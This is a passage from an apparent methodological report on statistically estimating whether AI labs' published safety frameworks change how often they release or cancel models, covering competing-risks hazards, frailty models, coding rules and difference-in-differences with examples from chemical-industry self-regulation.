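where the second factor is the average number of candidates per release. The gap grows from 6.8 months to 7.8. So this framework makes the lab release less often, even though the models it does release spend less time waiting. If the lab always had a replacement ready on the day of a cancellation, and needed the three months of training only after a release, the average gap would be 6.3 months in both cases.

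The cause-specific hazard ratio is 1 for release and 3 for cancellation, correctly showing that the framework left the release rate unchanged and tripled the cancellation rate. The subdistribution hazard ratio for release starts at 1 but falls to 0.65 after three months and 0.36 after six. A Fine–Gray regression, which assumes a constant ratio, would estimate an average of these values that depends on the study's length.

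That average is easy to misread as a slowdown. In a simulation with 10,000 cases, Paul Allison of Statistical Horizons included a variable that affected only the competing event. The cause-specific model gave it a coefficient of about −0.01 for the event under study, close to the true value of zero. The Fine–Gray model gave −0.21, as if the variable had reduced the rate by a fifth. *Introduction to the Analysis of Survival Data* (Austin, Lee and Fine, 2016) reports a similar difference in real data on heart failure patients. Cancer had almost no effect on the cause-specific hazard of cardiovascular death, but it lowered the subdistribution hazard by 18 percent because patients with cancer more often died of something else first.

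Cause-specific hazards, one for release and one for cancellation, are the better choice for this test. The analyst should show the cumulative incidence of both outcomes beside them. Young and colleagues recommend this kind of double reporting because a treatment can appear to prevent one event merely by causing another. In the example, the framework lowers the share of models released within six months by 13 percentage points and raises the share cancelled by 19.

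### Cancellation as ordinary censoring

Standard software estimates the cause-specific hazard of release by treating each cancelled candidate as censored on the day it was cancelled. The calculation is sound, but the result is easy to misinterpret.

It is a mistake to convert the result into a probability with the Kaplan–Meier method, the usual way to estimate a survival function from censored data. In the example, the method would give a six-month release probability of $1 - e^{-0.3 \times 6}$, or 83 percent, with or without the framework. The true shares are 62 and 75 percent. Austin and colleagues found a smaller error of this kind in their heart failure data, where the method gave a five-year risk of cardiovascular death of 43.0 percent instead of 36.8.

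The 83 percent figure is for a hypothetical world in which labs never cancel models, and it's unclear what they would do instead. Koller and colleagues use lung cancer as an example of this problem. If a new drug abolished deaths from it, other death rates might not change, but if everyone stopped smoking, deaths from heart disease would fall too. Similarly, a lab could avoid cancellations by releasing flawed models as they are or by repairing them all, which would take much longer.

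Labs don't choose at random which models to cancel, so it is also a mistake to assume that the cancelled candidates would have moved towards release as fast as the ones still waiting. The same assumption is reasonable for a model that is still waiting when the record closes, because the closing date has nothing to do with the model.

Suppose half of a lab's candidate models have no problems and a release hazard of 0.5 per month, while the other half have problems and a release hazard of 0.1 per month. The lab cancels no models without a framework, but with one it cancels the problem models at a hazard of 0.3 per month.

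| Per clean model and problem model | No framework | Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Expected releases | 2 | 1.25 |
| Expected months of waiting | 12 | 4.5 |
| Releases per month of waiting | 0.17 | 0.28 |

The apparent hazard ratio is 1.7 because the framework removed slow candidates from the risk set, not because it raised the release hazard of any model. Recording the quality of each candidate would fix this, but the relevant test results are usually private, and no statistical test can check the assumption from the outcomes alone. The Fine–Gray model doesn't solve the problem either. When Allison added an unrecorded cause that affected both events, both methods gave biased estimates, and Fine–Gray was usually worse.

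These problems can be ignored if cancellations are very rare. *Safety analysis of new medications in clinical trials* recommends a competing-risks analysis when competing events affect more than 10 percent of subjects, or when they are at least as common as the event of interest. Even without a framework, the lab in the first example eventually cancels 14 percent of its candidates, which is above the 10 percent threshold.

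### Coding rules

In the rules below, the release date is still the first day of open public access. A release stops the lab's clock only if it also meets the counting rule for major releases.

| What the lab does | Lab's clock | Candidate's clock |
|---|---|---|
| Gives access to invited users only | Keeps running | Keeps running; record the date |
| Announces that access will stay restricted | Keeps running | Stops, with "restricted" as the outcome |
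| Rolls the model out in stages | Stops on the first day of open access | Stops on the same day |
| Uses the model internally | Keeps running | Stops only if the lab rules out a release |
| Renames the model, then releases it | Stops at release | One clock, from the end of the original training |
| Trains the same model further, then releases it | Stops at release | One clock, from the end of the original training |
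| Drops the model and trains a successor from scratch | Runs until the successor's release | Stops as cancelled; the successor gets a new clock |
| Has not decided when the record closes | Censored | Censored |

Restricted access needs its own outcome category because a framework might lead a lab to restrict a model that it would otherwise have released or cancelled. Counting restricted models as released would hide the first effect, and counting them as cancelled would hide the second. A further analysis can use the first outside access of any kind as the event, to check whether the framework delayed the model itself or only its wider availability.

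Internal use is harder to code. Staff often use a model before its release, so the start of internal use is weak evidence of whether the lab will release it. The outcome is "internal only" once the lab says it won't release the model. Until then, the model is coded as still awaiting release.

Version names don't reliably identify candidates. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra, as Keverenge (2026) notes in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, but never released GPT-6.1 Astra. Each candidate should have its own identifier in the dataset, tied to a training run where the lab describes one.

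Whether a model counts as late or cancelled can depend on how the lab built its successor. Suppose a lab finishes a model on 1 March, shelves it on 1 May, finishes its successor on 1 June and releases that on 1 July. If the successor is the same model with more training, the dataset has one candidate that waited 122 days. If the lab trained the successor from scratch, the dataset has one cancellation after 61 days and one release after 30. The time between the lab's releases is the same in both cases. When the lab doesn't explain how the models are related, the analyst should run the analysis both ways.

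News reports won't settle whether a model was delayed or cancelled. In their headlines, the Associated Press described the GPT-6.1 Astra decision as a delay (*OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure*, 2026), while the Otago Daily Times described it as a cancellation (*OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*, 2026). A coder should look for the lab's own statement and keep the candidate open if the lab has said only that it won't release the model yet.

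### Labs that leave the frontier

If a lab closes, sells its business or stops building large models, its series of releases ends. This is a terminal event, like death in a medical study. Any candidates still awaiting release then count as cancelled, unless another company takes them over.

A lab's exit date should come from an announcement or a sale. A long period without a release is a bad criterion because the study is meant to measure such periods. A rule that removed labs after 300 days without a major release would have dropped Meta in January 2026, but Meta released Muse Spark that April, 368 days after Llama 4.

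A lab leaves the risk set when it exits. This accounts for exits adequately if they are unrelated to how fast labs release models, but slow labs may be more likely to give up. If several slow labs without frameworks left, the remaining labs without frameworks would be unusually fast, and labs with frameworks would look slow by comparison.

Joint models deal with this by estimating releases and exits together. *Empirical Comparison of Win Ratio and Joint Frailty Models* calls joint frailty models the standard approach when a terminal event may carry information about the repeated one. A frailty is an unrecorded tendency, here a lab's tendency to release faster or slower than its recorded traits predict. Böhnstedt, Gampe and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating delayed entry into the joint frailty model for recurrent events*, give a version that, adapted to a framework adopted partway through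 the record, is

$$\lambda_i(t) = u_i\,\lambda_0(t)\,e^{\beta x_i(t)}, \qquad q_i(t) = u_i^{\gamma}\,q_0(t)\,e^{\alpha x_i(t)}$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is lab $i$'s release hazard, $q_i$ is its exit hazard and $u_i$ is its frailty. The two processes are linked by $\gamma$. If $\gamma$ is negative, labs that release often are less likely to leave. If it is zero, exits carry no information about a lab's pace, and simple censoring works. Since $u_i$ is unobserved, the model averages the likelihood over a distribution for it, usually a gamma with a mean of 1. *Bayesian Semiparametric Joint Modeling of Gap-Time Distribution for Multitype Recurrent Events* (2025) extends the idea to several kinds of repeated event, so an analyst could use it to model a lab's public and restricted releases together.

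The Ghosh–Lin model is an alternative that avoids the frailty. It models the average number of releases per lab, counting none after an exit. *Efficient estimation of regression models for recurrent events* (Cortese and Scheike, 2026) improves the precision of this approach. The model's estimates combine a framework's effect on the pace of releases with its effect on exits. Suppose active labs make six major releases a year with or without a framework, but frameworks double the exit hazard from 0.1 to 0.2 per year. The release hazard ratio among active labs is 1, but the average number of releases per lab over three years falls from 15.6 to 13.5, a ratio of 0.87. The standard model also uses traits measured at the start of observation, so it doesn't directly fit labs that adopt a framework later.

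Neither approach is of much use with the present event table, which contains no exits and so provides no information about $\gamma$. The table also includes only labs with a scored model from 2025, so it omits any lab that left before then. Böhnstedt and colleagues warn that a sample of survivors has a different mix of frailties from the original population if the two processes are linked. Their correction divides each subject's likelihood by the subject's probability of surviving until study entry. For the data on AI labs, a simpler first step would be to drop the 2025 requirement and add the labs it excluded.

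### Cancellations that stay private

The dates of releases and announced restricted launches are public. Labs usually don't disclose when training ended, and they have little reason to announce when staff began using a model or when they dropped one. Even when a cancellation becomes public, the analyst may know when the model's time at risk ended but not when it began.

Cancellations that become public are unlikely to be typical. A lab may want credit for holding back a dangerous model but prefer not to mention one that was disappointing. Labs that have adopted safety frameworks may also disclose more cancellations than other labs, because the frameworks give them a reason to explain such decisions. Differences in disclosure could then be mistaken for an effect of the frameworks on cancellations.

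Suppose a lab discloses a share $p$ of its cancellations, with full dates, and the other cancelled candidates never enter the record. With constant hazards, the estimated release hazard is

$$\hat{h}_R = h_R\,\frac{h_R + h_C}{h_R + p\,h_C}$$

Take a case in which frameworks have no effect, and all labs have a release hazard of 0.30 and a cancellation hazard of 0.15.

| Share disclosed by adopters | Share disclosed by other labs | Apparent release hazard ratio |
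|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| 100% | 0% | 0.67 |
| 50% | 0% | 0.80 |
| 0% | 100% | 1.50 |

When adopters of safety frameworks disclose more, their records include more of the long waits that ended in cancellation. This makes the frameworks appear to slow releases by up to a third.

The bias is different if the public knows that a candidate exists but not that the lab has cancelled it. The candidate then stays in the risk set as if it were still awaiting release, which lowers the estimated release hazard. The Fine–Gray model also keeps cancelled candidates in the risk set, so the analyst would unintentionally be estimating a subdistribution hazard.

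Until labs publish more of these dates, the main analysis should use the lab's clock, which doesn't depend on knowing about cancellations. An analysis of candidates can supplement it if the analyst repeats the calculation for a wide range of values of $p$ and lets $p$ differ between adopters and other labs.

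## Allowing for unrecorded differences between labs

The event table doesn't show why OpenAI made five qualifying releases between 10 February and 17 December 2025 and Meta made one. Likely reasons include computing power available for training, staff, investor pressure, product strategy and how cautious managers are. If any of these differs between labs that have adopted a safety framework and labs that haven't, a hazard model's estimate of the framework's effect can include the effect of that difference.

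### What can be measured

Computing power has the best public proxy. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) estimates how much each lab uses, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates for the end of 2025 of 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.00 million for Meta and 0.62 million for SpaceXAI (formerly xAI).

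These are the five adopters in the event table. Epoch has no estimates yet for Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral or Moonshot, so an analyst can't use the figures to adjust the comparison between adopters and other labs for computing power. Epoch believes the five had more computing power than any other developer, so this unmeasured difference between the two groups is probably large.

| Difference between labs | Public proxy | Main weakness |
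|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Epoch AI's year-end estimates | Five American labs only; training isn't separated from serving users |
| Staff | Reported headcounts; job postings at OpenAI and Anthropic | Companies count staff differently; postings show only plans to hire |
| Funding pressure | Funding rounds, valuations, revenue | Of little use for Google, Meta or Alibaba, which can pay for AI from other businesses |
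| Product strategy | Whether a lab publishes its models' weights | Very crude |
| Internal caution | None | A lab's framework can't serve as the proxy, because its effect is what the study measures |

Epoch AI's *AI companies* warns that headcounts are not directly comparable across labs. OpenAI's total includes support staff whose counterparts at Google may not count as AI staff. Headcount is also becoming a worse measure of the work a lab can do. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents has recently doubled about every month.

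### A hazard that falls although no lab slows down

Take equal numbers of two kinds of lab. Fast labs have a constant hazard of 1/30 per day and slow labs a constant hazard of 1/120, so their average gaps are 30 and 120 days. All of them make a release on day 0, and the analyst, who can't tell them apart, calculates one hazard for the labs still waiting:

$$h(t) = \frac{\tfrac{1}{30}e^{-t/30} + \tfrac{1}{120}e^{-t/120}}{e^{-t/30} + e^{-t/120}}$$

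| Day | Fast labs among those still waiting | Pooled hazard per day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.021 |
| 30 | 32% | 0.016 |
| 60 | 18% | 0.013 |
| 120 | 5% | 0.010 |

The pooled hazard falls because the fast labs release first, so the labs that have yet to release are increasingly the slow ones. If every lab adopted a framework on day 30 and the record ended at each lab's next release, releases per lab-day would fall from 0.019 before adoption to 0.011 after it. The raw hazard ratio would be 0.59 even though adoption had no effect on any lab's release rate.

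The same selection probably explains why adopters in the 2025 data released 2.9 times as often as other labs up to day 90 of a gap, but at the same rate as other labs after that. Meta and xAI, the two slowest adopters, account for 27 percent of the adopters' lab-days up to day 90 and 75 percent of those after it, so the adopters' later rate mostly reflects slow labs. A change in the frameworks' effect at day 90 could produce the same pattern, and Balan and Putter (2020) warn in *A tutorial on frailty models* that the two explanations are hard to tell apart when each unit has few events.

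### Shared frailty

A frailty model gives each lab its own multiplier $z_i$. Added to the main model from earlier, it gives

$$\lambda_i(t) = Y_i(t)\,z_i\,\lambda_0(t)\,\exp\left(\beta x_i(t) + \gamma_{b(u_i(t))}\right)$$

All of a lab's gaps share the same $z_i$, so a lab with $z_i = 2$ always releases at twice the rate of a lab with $z_i = 1$ in the same circumstances. As in the joint model of releases and exits, the usual choice for the multipliers is a gamma distribution with a mean of 1. If its variance is $\nu$, its density is

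$$f(z) = \frac{\theta^\theta}{\Gamma(\theta)}\,z^{\theta-1}e^{-\theta z}, \qquad \theta = \frac{1}{\nu}$$

The invented fast and slow labs have multipliers of 1.6 and 0.4, a variance of 0.36.

The gamma is popular mainly because the mathematics is easy. Suppose lab $i$ has made $N_i$ releases and the model would expect $\Lambda_i$ from it if its multiplier were 1. The likelihood depends on the unknown multiplier only through

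$$E\left[z^{N_i}e^{-z\Lambda_i}\right] = \frac{\Gamma(\theta+N_i)}{\Gamma(\theta)}\cdot\frac{\theta^\theta}{(\theta+\Lambda_i)^{\theta+N_i}}$$

and the best estimate of the multiplier is

$$\hat{z}_i = \frac{\theta + N_i}{\theta + \Lambda_i}$$

This estimate lies between the lab's ratio of actual to predicted releases and the average multiplier of 1. For example, if the frailty variance is 0.25 and a lab made five releases when the model predicted 2.75, the ratio is 1.82 and the estimated multiplier is 1.33.

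To fit the model, the software starts with a trial value of $\nu$, then alternates between calculating the multipliers and refitting the Cox model with them held fixed until the results settle. It then tries other values of $\nu$ and keeps the one with the highest likelihood. Choosing the wrong frailty distribution may have little effect on the estimated hazard ratio. *Shared Frailty Methods for Complex Survival Data* (2022) describes extensive simulations in which the gamma model still estimated the covariate effects well when the true frailties were not gamma.

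The small number of labs is a much bigger problem. The frailty variance measures how much the labs' multipliers differ, and each lab has only one. Even if an analyst knew the multipliers of nine labs exactly, and they were roughly normally distributed, the 95 percent interval for their variance would run from about half the estimate to nearly four times it. *General Semiparametric Shared Frailty Model Estimation and Simulation with frailtySurv* (2017) reports a simulation with 100 groups of about six people, in which estimates of a frailty parameter of 2 had a standard deviation of 0.31. If the error shrinks with the square root of the number of groups, the standard deviation with nine groups would be about 1.

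With so few labs, the estimated frailty variance can easily be zero. The eight labs in the February to December 2025 comparison made 5, 5, 3, 2, 1, 3, 2 and 1 releases, with a mean of 2.75 and a variance of 2.5. If all eight released at random at the same constant rate, the variance would be about equal to the mean. The observed variance is slightly lower, so a gamma–Poisson model gives a frailty variance of zero. But a lab's releases are spaced more evenly than random events, which lowers the variance of the counts. Even with random spacing and a true frailty variance of 0.25, eight labs with 22 releases would give an estimate of zero about one time in three.

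An estimate of zero turns the frailty model back into the ordinary one, and the software then reports an interval that is too narrow. Balan and Putter note that the usual standard errors also ignore the uncertainty in the frailty variance. With this few labs, it is better to fix the variance at several plausible values and show the result for each. For the 2025 comparison, assuming random spacing, they are:

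| Assumed frailty variance | Hazard ratio | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 0.63 to 4.1 |
| 0.25 | 1.6 | 0.49 to 5.2 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 0.29 to 8.9 |

The hazard ratio stays at 1.6 because the model assumes that frailty is unrelated to adoption, so fast labs are as likely to adopt as slow ones. Under this assumption, OpenAI and Anthropic, which have high counts, are among the adopters only by chance.

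This assumption is doubtful here. The adopters include the labs with the most computing power, and the reasons why some labs adopt may themselves be linked to how fast they release. If adopters would release $m$ times as often as other labs even without frameworks, a comparison between the groups estimates

$$m\,e^\beta$$

With $m = 1.5$, a framework that lowered the hazard by 20 percent would appear to raise it by 20 percent.

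### A separate baseline for each lab

The alternative is to estimate each lab's multiplier freely, without assuming a distribution:

$$\lambda_i(t) = Y_i(t)\,a_i\,\lambda_0(t)\,e^{\beta x_i(t)}$$

Each lab now has its own baseline $a_i\lambda_0(t)$, and the labs share only its shape over the calendar. (If each lab also had its own shape, every risk set would contain a single lab and there would be nothing to compare.) To see what this does to stable differences, suppose the shared baseline is constant. If lab $i$ has $E_{0i}$ lab-days before adoption and $E_{1i}$ after it, the chance that any one of its releases falls after adoption is

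$$\frac{a_i e^\beta E_{1i}}{a_i e^\beta E_{1i} + a_i E_{0i}} = \frac{e^\beta E_{1i}}{e^\beta E_{1i} + E_{0i}}$$

Unlike in a frailty model, the multiplier $a_i$ cancels, which removes the effect of everything about the lab that doesn't change, whether or not it is related to adoption.

The drawback is that only labs observed both before and after adoption provide evidence about $\beta$. If a lab never adopts a framework, none of its releases can fall after adoption, whatever the framework's effect. Such labs help only to estimate the shared calendar trend. In the 2025 comparison, no lab changed status, so this model cannot estimate $\beta$.

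In the full event table, only Meta made releases both before and after adoption, and its rate ratio is 0.75, with an exact interval from 0.01 to 9.3. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral released 8 percent more often after Meta's adoption date than before it, and adjusting for this increase lowers Meta's ratio to 0.69. One more release by Meta after adoption would have put both ratios above 1.

Combining all five adopters, still with a constant baseline, gives a ratio of 3.7, further from 1 than the raw ratio of 2.0. With stable differences between labs removed, the ratio depends entirely on how each lab's release rate changed after adoption, so it also reflects the speed-up in releases across the industry. Three of the five labs also adopted within 92 days of their first recorded release, when any lab is unlikely to release again. At the average release rates for each stage of the gap between releases,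 those three labs together would have made only about 0.9 releases before adoption, so the fact that they made none is weak evidence that they released more slowly before adoption.

A frailty model falls between the pooled model and the model with separate baselines. When the frailty variance is zero, it makes no allowance for differences between labs, and as the variance grows, its estimate depends more on comparisons within each lab. If the other two models give very different hazard ratios, as they do here, the analyst should report both, because a frailty estimate between them would be no more trustworthy.

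### When one release speeds up the next

Labs can also have short gaps between releases because each release helps with the next, which statisticians call event dependence. Successive models may share code, staff or a base model (a trained model from which a lab develops several versions). Epoch AI's model database could help to identify such cases, but it records a base model for only 19 percent of its entries.

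Frailty and event dependence leave similar traces. In a gamma frailty model with no event dependence, the hazard given the lab's past releases is

$$\lambda_0(t)\,\frac{1+\nu N(t^-)}{1+\nu\Lambda_0(t)}$$

where $N(t^-)$ is the number of releases before date $t$ and $\Lambda_0(t)$ is the number an average lab would have made. The predicted hazard jumps after every release, although the release has no effect on the next one. It simply provides more evidence that the lab is fast.

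Box-Steffensmeier and De Boef (2006), in *Repeated events survival models*, proposed a conditional frailty model to separate the two. It adds a frailty to the gap-time version of the Prentice–Williams–Peterson model, which has a separate baseline for each gap number $j$:

$$\lambda_{ij}(t) = z_i\,h_{0j}(t - t_{i,j-1})\,e^{\beta x_i(t)}$$

They tested it on 1,000 simulated datasets of 100 subjects, with a treatment whose true coefficient was −1, a hazard ratio of 0.37. In some simulations the subjects had different underlying rates, in some the baseline hazard rose in proportion to the event number, and in some both were true. These are the average estimates:

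| Model | Stable differences only | Event dependence only | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional frailty | −0.99 | −1.01 | −0.99 | −1.02 |
| Frailty, one baseline | −0.97 | −1.69 | −1.41 | −1.01 |
| Andersen–Gill | −0.75 | −1.30 | −0.71 | −1.00 |
| Prentice–Williams–Peterson, gap time | −0.55 | −1.00 | −0.52 | −1.01 |
| Prentice–Williams–Peterson, total time | −0.48 | −1.01 | −0.39 | −1.01 |

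Only the conditional frailty model gave estimates close to the true value of −1 in every case. When both processes were present, its 95 percent intervals contained the true value 90 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for the gap-time model without frailty. The model without frailty estimated that the treatment cut the hazard by 41 percent, when the true reduction was 63 percent. This underestimate comes from grouping subjects by their number of earlier events, a source of bias that Shi and colleagues described.

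The bias in the Andersen–Gill results may come from the simulation's limit of six events per subject. If fast subjects left the risk set after their sixth event, more of them would have left the untreated group, making the treatment look weaker. A rough calculation on that assumption gives −0.77, close to the simulated −0.75. Labs don't leave the record after a fixed number of releases, so stable differences unrelated to adoption wouldn't bias the basic Andersen–Gill ratio in this way. They can bias the version that adds the time since the last release, so a frailty is worth trying there.

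The estimate of −1.30 under event dependence isn't necessarily an error either. If each release speeds up the next, a framework that delays one release also delays later ones. A model with a separate baseline for each gap number leaves out these later delays and estimates only the direct effect on each gap. The larger effect, −1.30, is more useful to someone who wants to know how many fewer models a lab releases.

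Comparing the models on real data can help separate the effect of earlier events from unrecorded differences between patients. For 128 patients with a disease that causes repeated infections, Box-Steffensmeier and De Boef estimated a frailty variance of 0.61 with the ordinary frailty model but zero with the conditional model, and concluded that one infection made the next more likely. For 956 patients with cystic fibrosis, the conditional model gave a variance of 2.07, and the apparent differences between first and later events largely disappeared.

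The method has also been used for institutions. *Event dependence in U.S. executions* gives each American state a frailty to account for traits such as a culture tolerant of the death penalty. These traits are about as hard to record as a lab's internal caution.

Nine labs are too few for the full conditional frailty model. In simulations where few subjects had repeated events, Box-Steffensmeier and De Boef found that all the models gave biased estimates of the treatment effect, and that the conditional model estimated the frailty variance less well than the ordinary frailty model did. An analyst could use only two baselines, one for a lab's first three gaps and one for the rest. But later gaps also fall later in the calendar and come mostly from fast labs, so even two baselines may not separate the causes.

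### Differences that change over time

A frailty and a lab-specific baseline both describe a lab by one number that is fixed throughout the record, so neither can adjust for a difference between labs that changes over time. Computing power has changed greatly, and by Epoch AI's estimates OpenAI's rose about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. The next table uses medians from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) and its launch announcement. The growth figures are this report's calculations from those medians.

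| Lab | End of 2024, H100 equivalents | End of 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1,190,000 | 5.7 times |
| OpenAI | 386,000 | 1,743,000 | 4.5 times |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1,583,000 | 3.8 times |

The calendar baseline removes only the growth shared by all labs. Suppose one lab's release rate rises by 50 percent a year relative to the others because its computing power grows faster, and the lab adopts a framework halfway through a two-year record. Without the framework, its average relative rate in the second year would be 1.5 times that in the first, so a true hazard ratio of 0.8 would appear as 1.2, even with a separate baseline for the lab.

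Adding computing power to the model as a time-varying variable could help, but the current figures are poorly suited to it. They are so uncertain that the order of the growth rates in the table could be wrong. For example, Epoch's 90 percent interval for Google DeepMind at the end of 2024 runs from 214,000 to 775,000. The totals also include the chips that serve users, so a popular release raises a lab's measured computing power, and the variable is partly a result of earlier releases.

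The figures are available only for the end of each year. Drawing a line between them would give a value for every day, but the value for June would depend on releases made in the autumn. This would break Andersen and Gill's rule that a variable may depend only on the past. The analyst should instead use the most recent year-end figure, although it will be almost a year out of date by December.

Frailties can also change over time, and in some models they take a new value in each period. Estimating these changes requires enough releases per lab in each period. The event table lists only five releases in 2024 and five in 2025 even for OpenAI.

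## Separating the effect of a commitment from its causes and its timing

Labs choose whether and when to publish a safety framework. If adopters then release more slowly or more quickly, the cause may be the framework, whatever led them to adopt it, or something else that happened around the same time. None of the models described so far can distinguish these explanations without further assumptions.

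### Who joins a voluntary code

The first labs to adopt safety commitments were Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which also have the most computing power and release models often. Economists know this problem from other voluntary codes. The best-studied is Responsible Care, which the US Chemical Manufacturers Association created in 1989 after the Bhopal disaster and years of falling public trust. Every member had to adopt it. The code required firms to keep reducing their waste but let them choose their own targets. The association did not require outside verification of the results and had not expelled anyone for falling short.

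King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, followed about 1,500 chemical firms and their 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each plant's reported emissions by toxicity and compared them with those of similar-sized plants in the same line of business. Firms were more likely to be members if they were large, well known, focused on chemicals, or more polluting than others in their line of business. The code attracted companies with a reputation to protect and companies that needed protection from criticism, so members differed from non-members in ways that would affect their emissions even without the code.

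Members' relative emissions then improved more slowly than those of comparable non-members. When King and Lenox gave each firm its own baseline, the estimated difference grew from −0.045 to −0.070 on their scale but was no longer statistically significant, with a 95 percent interval from about −0.15 to 0.01. With separate baselines, only the firms that joined or left during the study provide evidence, and there were few of them. The AI data have the same weakness, since only Meta provides evidence of this kind.

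In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to remove the selection with instruments. An instrument is something that makes a firm more likely to join but affects its pollution only through joining. Suppose local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey pushes the whole company towards the code. That pressure doesn't directly clean up a Dow plant in Louisiana, so the Louisiana plant's emissions can be used to estimate the effect of membership. With 3,278 plants observed from 1988 to 2001, they found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent, while the average plant cut its pollution by 4 percent a year.

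That figure is fragile. An earlier version, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used a smaller sample and found no average change in pollution per employee, though some specifications gave a 7 to 9 percent rise in air pollution. The only result the studies share is that they found no sign of the code reducing members' pollution. They also show that the direction of selection bias is hard to guess. Firms that would have cleaned up anyway may join, making the code look more effective than it is. It may look less effective than it is if firms join because they find it hard to clean up and want help.

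Selection could bias the estimate in either direction for AI labs too. A cautious lab that would have released slowly anyway may adopt a commitment early, or a lab may adopt one because it expects to build powerful models soon and is about to speed up its releases. A separate baseline for each lab removes the first bias if the lab's caution is stable, but it can't remove the second. A good instrument would help with both, but it's hard to think of one. Invitations to sign the Seoul commitments made labs more likely to adopt, but governments presumably invited prominent labs, which release often.

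### An acceleration that reached every lab

Epoch AI estimates that the best score on its capabilities index has grown 90 percent faster since April 2024 than in the two years before. It links the acceleration to reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning. April 2024 was seven months after Anthropic published its framework, four months after OpenAI did and one month before Google DeepMind did. The estimate concerns capability, but releases also sped up in the same period, which distorted the earlier comparison of these three labs before and after adoption.

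Difference-in-differences deals with this by subtracting the change among units that did not adopt. In a comparison of this kind, King and Lenox found that non-members' yearly emission cuts grew by about 11 percentage points after Responsible Care began, while members' grew by about 2. The difference-in-differences is about −9 points, which measures the code's effect on members if both groups would have improved equally without it.

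This assumption, known as parallel trends, causes trouble when the outcome is a waiting time. Deaner and Ku (2024), in *Causal Duration Analysis with Diff-in-Diff*, give the example of two groups of jobseekers, of whom 80 and 60 percent have found work. For the difference to stay at 20 points, those still unemployed in the first group must find jobs at twice the rate of those in the second, and at three times the rate once the shares reach 90 and 70 percent. The shares instead converge because neither can exceed 100 percent, and the method counts this convergence as an effect. In one of their simulated examples, the resulting bias is about four times the true effect. An analyst who compared the share of labs that had released a model since a given date would have the same problem.

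Deaner and Ku's solution is to assume parallel trends in the hazards. Let $h_A^{*}(t)$ be the hazard that adopters would have had without frameworks and $h_B(t)$ the hazard of the other labs. Then for any dates $s$ and $t$, either the hazards change by the same amount,

$$h_A^{*}(t) - h_A^{*}(s) = h_B(t) - h_B(s)$$

or they change by the same factor:

$$\frac{h_A^{*}(t)}{h_A^{*}(s)} = \frac{h_B(t)}{h_B(s)}$$

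The method is for events that happen once, but the choice between the two assumptions matters just as much for repeated releases. In this invented example, that choice determines whether frameworks appear to speed up releases or slow them down.

| Releases per 100 lab-days | Before adoption | After adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Other labs | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Adopters, observed | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Adopters without frameworks, if hazards change by the same amount | 1.0 | 1.3 |
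| Adopters without frameworks, if hazards change by the same factor | 1.0 | 1.6 |

The hazard ratio is 1.4/1.3, or 1.08, under one assumption and 1.4/1.6, or 0.88, under the other. A Cox model with a shared calendar baseline always imposes a shared factor, because it multiplies every lab's hazard by the same $\lambda_0(t)$. Nothing about AI development makes a shared factor more plausible than a shared amount, so the analyst should report both ratios.

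Assuming a shared amount instead of a shared factor changes Meta's adjusted ratio only from 0.69 to 0.67 (an original calculation from the event table), because the other labs' rate changed so little.

Because labs adopted frameworks at different times, an analyst may end up comparing a new adopter with an earlier one. For example, the change in Meta's release pace in February 2025 might be compared with the change in OpenAI's. If OpenAI's framework, by then over a year old, was slowing its releases more and more, Meta would seem to have sped up. Models that estimate a single hazard ratio for all adopters make such comparisons automatically, and the comparisons are harmless only if a framework's effect stays constant after adoption.

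*Efficient Difference-in-Differences and Event Study Estimators* (2025) sets out two ways to avoid them. One compares each adopter only with units that never adopt, and needs parallel trends only after adoption. The other also uses units that have not adopted yet, which adds data but needs parallel trends in every period. Anthropic's comparison group would then include OpenAI for three months and Meta for over sixteen. An analyst can check part of this stronger assumption by seeing whether the groups moved together before anyone adopted.

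The data on AI labs barely allow that check. Deaner and Ku require at least two periods of data from before the change, and four of the five adopters in the event table have no completed gap before adoption. The labs that never adopted a framework are also an awkward comparison group because most are Chinese. If US chip controls kept them from speeding up as much as American labs, frameworks would appear to accelerate releases. Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich (2025) also point out in *Inference with few treated units* that standard errors can be unreliable when only a few units are treated, even in a large sample.

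Revisions also complicate the analysis because they make the treatment recur. Zhu's archive has nine labelled versions of Anthropic's policy and two of OpenAI's. *First as Tragedy?* (2026) extends difference-in-differences to recurring treatments and states that parallel trends then requires the underlying trend not to depend on a unit's whole sequence of treatments. That is a strong assumption here, since a lab may revise its framework often because its models are improving fast.

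### Frameworks published just before a launch

Several labs have published a framework, or a new version of one, within days of a launch.

| Lab | Document | Next launch | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Version 2.0, 15 October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet update, 22 October 2024 | 7 |
| xAI | First draft, 10 February 2025 | Grok 3, 17 February 2025 | 7 |
| OpenAI | Second version, 15 April 2025 | o3, 16 April 2025 | 1 |
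| Anthropic | Version 2.2, 14 May 2025 | Claude Opus 4, 22 May 2025 | 8 |

A document published the day before a launch is very unlikely to have caused the launch. More likely, the approaching launch prompted the document, perhaps because the lab wanted to release the new model under the new rules.

An analyst who treated each revision as a cause would get a striking and wrong result. In the 60 days before the three revisions in the table, the two labs made no major releases. In the 60 days from each revision, they made four. Three of those four are the launches in the table. (These cases come from a list of revisions that preceded launches, so they can't show how common the pattern is. For that, someone would have to check every version in Zhu's archive against a window fixed in advance.)

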